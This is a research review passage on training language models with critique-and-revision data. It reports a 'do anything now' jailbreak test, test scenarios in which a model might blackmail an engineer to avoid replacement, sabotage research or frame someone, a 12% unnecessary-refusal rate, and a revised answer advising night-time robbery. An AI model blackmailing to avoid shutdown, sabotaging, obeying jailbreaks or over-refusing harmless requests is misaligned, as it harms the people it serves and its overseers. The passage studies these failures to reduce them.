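Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the supervised stage with much smaller models. They mostly followed it with DPO instead of reinforcement learning.

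The earliest of these replications is *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B wrote the revisions, and the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version on them, the same division of roles as in 2022. They took about 42,600 of Anthropic's red-team prompts, using half for fine-tuning and saving the other half for DPO. They mixed the revisions with UltraChat, a public collection of helpful conversations.

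Adding revisions did not make the model less helpful. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that a strong model grades from 1 to 10, the score rose from about 6.25 to 6.38 with a small share of revisions, and kept rising as the share grew. Hugging Face attributes this to the model that wrote the revisions, the instruction-tuned Mistral. It was a strong model, and the model trained on its revisions probably gained some general skill as well as learning to refuse.

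DPO did not appear to improve safety. The table shows how many of ten red-team prompts each model handled without producing undesirable content. The jailbreak was a text telling the model to act as an AI that can "do anything now".

| Training | Plain prompt | With jailbreak | Jailbreak plus a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions, SFT only | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Revisions, SFT and DPO | 10 | 5 | 7 |
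| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Ten prompts are too few to settle the apparent conflict with Anthropic's finding that the second stage made the model much more harmless. A model that failed on a quarter of all such prompts would still pass all ten about 6% of the time, and when both models get full marks, the test can't show a difference between them. The jailbreak columns leave more room for a difference, though a modest one could easily go unnoticed.

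The tie may also have arisen because the DPO pairs compared revisions with original answers, and the model had already learned to produce revisions. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for general instruction-following. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger teacher's answers consistently matched or beat reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and the feedback added less when the fine-tuning data was better.

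Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, had less success replicating the method with Llama 3-8B. Zhang first taught the model to follow instructions, had it revise its answers to harmful questions, and fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the final revisions. GPT-4o then judged pairs of answers from the resulting model, and Zhang used about 5,000 of these judgements for DPO. Attacks using a public set of harmful prompts succeeded 71% of the time against the instruction-tuned baseline and 42% against the final model. The MT-Bench average fell from 6.05 to 5.46.

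These figures describe the model after DPO, so they don't show how much of the change came from the revisions. Most of the loss of helpfulness was in the second half of each MT-Bench conversation, where the score dropped by a full point, compared with 0.2 in the first half. Anthropic and Hugging Face mixed helpful answers in with the revisions, but Zhang doesn't mention doing so. If Zhang left them out, that may explain some of the loss.

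The final model also tended to get stuck at the end of an answer, wishing the user a great day over and over. Zhang traced this to the supervised stage, where many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. Fine-tuning makes everything in an example more probable, including its defects, so a model that learns to repeat emojis could plausibly come to repeat sentences too.

Zhang concludes that small models may be poor at improving themselves, and suggests that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model avoided the collapse because it was larger. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Hugging Face reported no collapse with a model slightly smaller than Zhang's. Hugging Face's revisions came from a more capable chat model, guided by worked examples, so the quality of the data may matter more than the size of the model being trained.

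A later Stanford course project, Zhang's *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering* (2026), pursued that possibility by using GPT-4o-mini to remove emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off fragments from the revisions. Zhang instructed the model to preserve the meaning and, in particular, never to make a refusal weaker or stronger. The model cleaned the answer pairs for DPO in the same way.

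Training on the cleaned data was stable. The fine-tuning loss fell smoothly from 2.06 to 1.73, and during DPO the share of pairs in which the model favoured the preferred answer rose from 32% to 68%. These curves can't establish that the cleaning prevented collapse, although Zhang takes them as evidence that it did. A falling loss shows that the model is learning to imitate its examples, and by Zhang's account the DPO curves resemble the healthy part of the earlier run, which ended in a model that repeated itself. Zhang prepared tests of helpfulness, safety and repetition for the new models but reported no scores.

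## Later uses of critique-and-revision data

The 2022 supervised stage kept the revisions and discarded the original answers and critiques. Researchers have since used the discarded parts too, and have applied critique and revision to goals other than refusing harmful requests.

### Revisions as preferred answers

Every round of the loop leaves two answers to the same prompt, and the model wrote the second to improve on the first. Hugging Face turned this into preference data. For 21,300 red-team prompts, it labelled the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one, then trained on the pairs with DPO. If $y^{+}$ is the revision, $y^{-}$ the original and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the model before DPO, the loss for one pair is

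$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and the constant $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. Training lowers the loss by making the revision more likely and the original less likely than they were at the start.

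In the second stage of the 2022 method, SL-CAI wrote both answers in each pair, and an AI model judged which was better under a principle. When a pair consists of an original answer and its revision, no judge is needed, because the revision is always labeled as the better answer. Skipping the judge saves a step but removes a check on the label, so the pair enters training with the same label even if the revision kept the harmful content or the original was already harmless.

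A revision pair also usually contrasts a compliant answer with a refusal, rather than one refusal with another. A model can learn a lot from that contrast if it still complies with harmful requests, but less if it has already been fine-tuned on the revisions, as Hugging Face's model had been.

In *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, Bevan (2024) expected the sharper contrast to give DPO a stronger signal, and tried the method in eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Serbian and Filipino. Bevan started from about 7,000 public red-team prompts, each labelled with the harms it involves, and inserted those labels into Anthropic's principles, so every critique concerned a harm relevant to the prompt. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model with its refusals removed wrote the answers and revisions. Bevan then trained the pretrained version of that model on a mixture containing 15% safety data, first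 with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO.

GPT-4o judged the models' answers to 600 new prompts. It rated 31% of answers as harmful for a baseline fine-tuned only on general data, 25% for the model trained on critiqued revisions, 14% for a model trained on revisions made without a critique, and 25% for Mistral's own chat model. Harms specific to one language or culture fell more than universal ones, perhaps because earlier training had already dealt with the universal ones.

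Skipping the critique worked better, which conflicts with the 2022 ablation, where critiques helped small models. Bevan suspects that faulty data explains the result. The model often began a revision by announcing that it was a revision, and for unknown reasons it did this more after writing a critique. The experiment is therefore a poor test of critiques. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the preference pairs, since the baseline had neither safety examples nor DPO. Some of the pairs were weak because the model that wrote the original answers retained enough safety training that some of those answers were already harmless.

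### Changing the principles

Bai and colleagues expected that their method could also change a model's tone or persona. Hugging Face tried this by altering two principles to produce refusals in the style of Grok, xAI's sarcastic assistant. The critique requests still concerned prejudice and crime, but one revision request now had the model call out prejudice sarcastically, and the other had it turn down criminal plans "with a bit of humor".

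The tone was clear in the model's answers. When asked how to embezzle money, it told the user to pump the brakes before a joyride to "Embezzlementville". But the humorous revisions weren't always safe. In a training example that Hugging Face published as one of the funny ones, a user asked whether morning or night was better for robbing a convenience store. The revised answer mocked the idea, then recommended night because fewer people would be around, before suggesting a legal way to make money.

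On the same ten red-team prompts, the sarcastic model avoided undesirable content nine times after supervised fine-tuning and ten times after DPO. With the jailbreak added, the counts were seven and nine. DPO looks more useful here than with the ordinary refusals, although a difference of two prompts could be due to chance. Hugging Face still recommends the version without DPO, because the DPO version was too snarky.

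*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger change to the principles. It compares two ways of deriving a constitution from public input. One infers principles from people's choices between answers, and the other also uses the reasons people gave for their choices and their general statements about how AI should behave. The first method produced ten principles, all about clarity, detail and helpfulness, while the second method's list also included avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias.

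The researchers trained one model on each constitution, following the two-stage method from 2022 but with DPO in place of reinforcement learning. An instruction-tuned Mistral model revised its answers to 2,000 red-team prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Mistral 7B on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each of 4,000 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini picked the one that better fitted a randomly chosen principle.

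The two models scored nearly the same on standard tests of knowledge and social bias, but they differed much more on 100 red-team prompts. The researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the answers from the model whose constitution mentioned harm, and in 37% of the answers from the other. The gap is large given that the revision request for both models included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, whatever the principle. The content of the principles evidently matters more than their number, which had made no difference to harmlessness in 2022. The experiment can't separate the effect of the revisions from that of the AI judgements, because both used the constitution.

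### Recycling revisions from a model in use

In *Reflect*, a model rates its answer against every principle and revises it only if a rating is low. The method was designed to run while people use the model. Each revision improves one answer and takes roughly four to five times as many tokens as a single prompted answer. Bell and colleagues tested whether training on the accumulated revisions could teach the model to give better answers directly, without the extra tokens.

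The researchers simulated ordinary use with 2,000 prompts from logged chatbot conversations. The twelve principles were deliberately unusual so that earlier training was unlikely to have covered them. One was to avoid a human-centred view, and another was to include a historical parallel from outside the West. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-Mini on 1,664 revised answers, and separately ran DPO on 1,364 pairs of original and revised answers. They tested the models without showing them the principles, and GPT-4.1 scored how well the answers followed each principle, from 1 to 5.

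| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini, no further training | 1.68 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 1.70 |
| After supervised fine-tuning on the revisions | 4.60 |

Supervised fine-tuning scored close to the 4.65 that the full *Reflect* procedure reached with the same constitution. DPO had almost no effect, probably because of how the pairs were built. In *Reflect*, the model sees the whole constitution before it writes its first answer, so the rejected answers already followed most of the principles. DPO teaches only the difference between the two answers in a pair. If both contain a historical parallel, the model doesn't learn from that pair to include one. DPO also used a learning-rate multiplier one-twentieth of that for supervised fine-tuning. The result is a reason for caution with this kind of pair, but it doesn't show that DPO fails on revisions in general.

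When Bell and colleagues ran the fine-tuned models inside *Reflect*, however, the final answers could be worse than those of an ordinary model. They suspect that the models had learned to imitate the form of a compliant answer, for example by naming principles, and that this kept the self-rating from catching real violations. An AI judge might make the same mistake, so the score of 4.60 may be somewhat too high. The problem also complicates the idea of a continuing cycle in which each trained model produces the revisions for the next.

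### Training on the correction

A model trained only on finished revisions never practises noticing its own mistakes. *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides this practice by training reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, to recover from a bad start.

The researchers let the model reason about a harmful request without safety rules, then take an excerpt of the reasoning that leads towards a harmful answer. They start a new attempt with this excerpt, add safety rules to the prompt, and have the model continue. If it fails to refuse, they add a hint that the request is harmful and the opening may be flawed. A separate classifier then selects the examples in which the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one.

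Fine-tuning leaves out the rules and the hint but keeps the flawed opening:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(z, y \mid x, \hat{z})\big]$$

Here $x$ is the request, $\hat{z}$ the flawed opening, $z$ the reasoning that corrects it and $y$ the final answer. Because the model is only conditioned on $\hat{z}$, it learns how to continue from a flawed opening without learning to write one. The fine-tuned model then generates the data for the next round.

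After two rounds, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave harmless answers to 94% of prompts, averaged over six collections of jailbreaks, up from 22% at the start. Ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning produced with the same rules raised the share from 22% to 81%. Safety scores fell when Wu and colleagues removed the hints, either alone or together with the flawed openings. The method also leads to unnecessary refusals, which made up about 12% of answers on tests of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

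A Qwen model trained this way also became safer when using software tools, even though its training examples were all single exchanges. Its score on a test of such tasks rose from 42% to 71%. Anthropic had found that its own safety training in chat carried over to tool use much less well.

### Anthropic's "difficult advice" dataset

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long constitution that explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants. Anthropic said in the announcement that Claude uses the constitution to write several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible answers and answers that fit the constitution's values. The two stages of the 2022 method also produced these two kinds of data, but Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether it still uses the original critique-and-revision loop.

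A method closely similar to the critique-and-revision loop appeared in May in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic dealt with agentic misalignment, its term for harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative while working with tools. The tests are fictional scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one, the model reads in a company's emails that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, and it could use the affair to blackmail the engineer. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model takes the unethical option, averaged over the three scenarios.

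The researchers blame a gap in Anthropic's training of the Claude 4 models, in which nearly all the harmlessness data consisted of chats without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

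The researchers first tried training on good behaviour in scenarios much like the test. They generated tens of thousands of these scenarios, sampled the model's responses and kept about 10,000 in which it resisted temptation. Fine-tuning on these responses lowered Claude Sonnet 4's misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

They then sampled new responses with an extra instruction, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training, which is again context distillation. In the new responses, the model made the same decisions as in the first dataset but reasoned more about its ethical obligations. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. A comparison with equal numbers of examples gave similar results, so dataset size doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the post,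 describes this step as rewriting the responses, but in the longer version the model wrote new ones.

The rewriting came with a different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Kutasov and colleagues built it in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections.
2. For these sections, they generated scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
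3. Claude drafted the prompt.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it, for example by removing background that a real user wouldn't bother to give.
5. Claude answered the prompt, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. A new instance of Claude reviewed the whole exchange with the relevant section in view, and rewrote the answer to fit that section as closely as possible.

In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be allowed to act without human approval. The present limit dates from an incident in which an automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, but attackers now exploit the delay that approval causes. Claude declines to name a new limit, because the people responsible for the grid should make that decision. It explains why, then helps by suggesting that easily reversible measures could run at once while riskier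 ones wait for approval. SL-CAI's training data contained few responses like this, since most of its revisions were refusals of requests that nobody should fulfil.

The researchers repeated the training with single steps left out. The table puts these results beside the earlier attempts.

| Additional training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, filtered for good behaviour | 15% |
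| Scenarios like the tests, answered under an extra instruction | 3% |
| The same method with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Difficult advice, all six steps | 1% |
| Difficult advice without the prompt rewrite (step 4) | 2% |
| Difficult advice without the answer rewrite (step 6) | 19% |

Without the final rewrite, the advice dataset hardly helped. Kutasov and colleagues describe the effect as a nineteenfold reduction, but the drop of 18 percentage points is a more reliable measure, because a small change in the ratio's 1% denominator would change the ratio a lot. The result is still much stronger evidence for rewriting than the 2022 ablations, which scored only the revised texts. The difference between 1% and 2% for the prompt rewrite is within the margin of error.

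The final step combines a second attempt, a review and a close reading of one section of the constitution, and the researchers did not test these separately. Step 5 already included an instruction to follow the constitution, so the instruction alone was evidently not enough. In a related pipeline for synthetic documents about the constitution, Claude must list a draft's problems before rewriting it, as in the original critique-and-revision method. Claude may return a good draft unchanged, and a later step scores the results and filters out poor ones.

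The advice dataset differs from SL-CAI's in most other respects. Its prompts are dilemmas that an ordinary user might have, not attempts to extract harmful content. A section chosen to fit the prompt guides the rewrite, instead of a principle drawn at random, and there is one rewrite instead of four. The first answer comes from a model that already has safety training and is trying to follow the constitution, so the rewrite has to improve an answer that is already decent.

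The most important difference may be the purpose of the revisions. SL-CAI revised answers mainly to remove harm, though the revisions often included a reason for refusing. Kutasov and colleagues want the model to learn why one course of action is better than another, and they think the advice data works because it teaches ethical reasoning. By reasoning they mean the explanation in the answer itself, since the model's private thinking was switched off. The fall from 15% to 3% supports their view, because both datasets showed the same good decisions, but it isn't conclusive, because the extra instructions also encouraged particular values, such as transparency and deference to human decisions.

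The advice dataset was also much smaller, at about 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the scenario data that reached the same rate. Its examples look nothing like the tests, so it is less likely that the model merely learned to recognise a trap. On a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, the model trained on advice did better than the models trained on scenarios. Anthropic saw the risk of narrow training in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained on the scenario data. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unrelated situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

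To test whether gains from supervised training survive reinforcement learning, the researchers prepared four versions of a smaller, Haiku-class model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three first trained on synthetic documents about the constitution. One of these then trained on the same generic data, another on high-quality chats about avoiding harm, and the third on chats about Claude's values. All four then went through the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness. According to Anthropic, the versions that started out more aligned remained more aligned throughout.

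This experiment is close to the comparison missing from the 2022 paper, because only the starting point varied. It shows that a better supervised start can still matter after reinforcement learning. But it doesn't show how much rewritten answers alone contribute, because all three improved versions had trained on the documents and the researchers don't say whether any version used the advice dataset.

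Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which never misbehaved in the three scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee good behaviour elsewhere, and that the methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning rewarded cheating. Their experiments used models pretrained before the scenarios became public, so the pretraining data can't have included the tests, but later models may have been trained on text about them.
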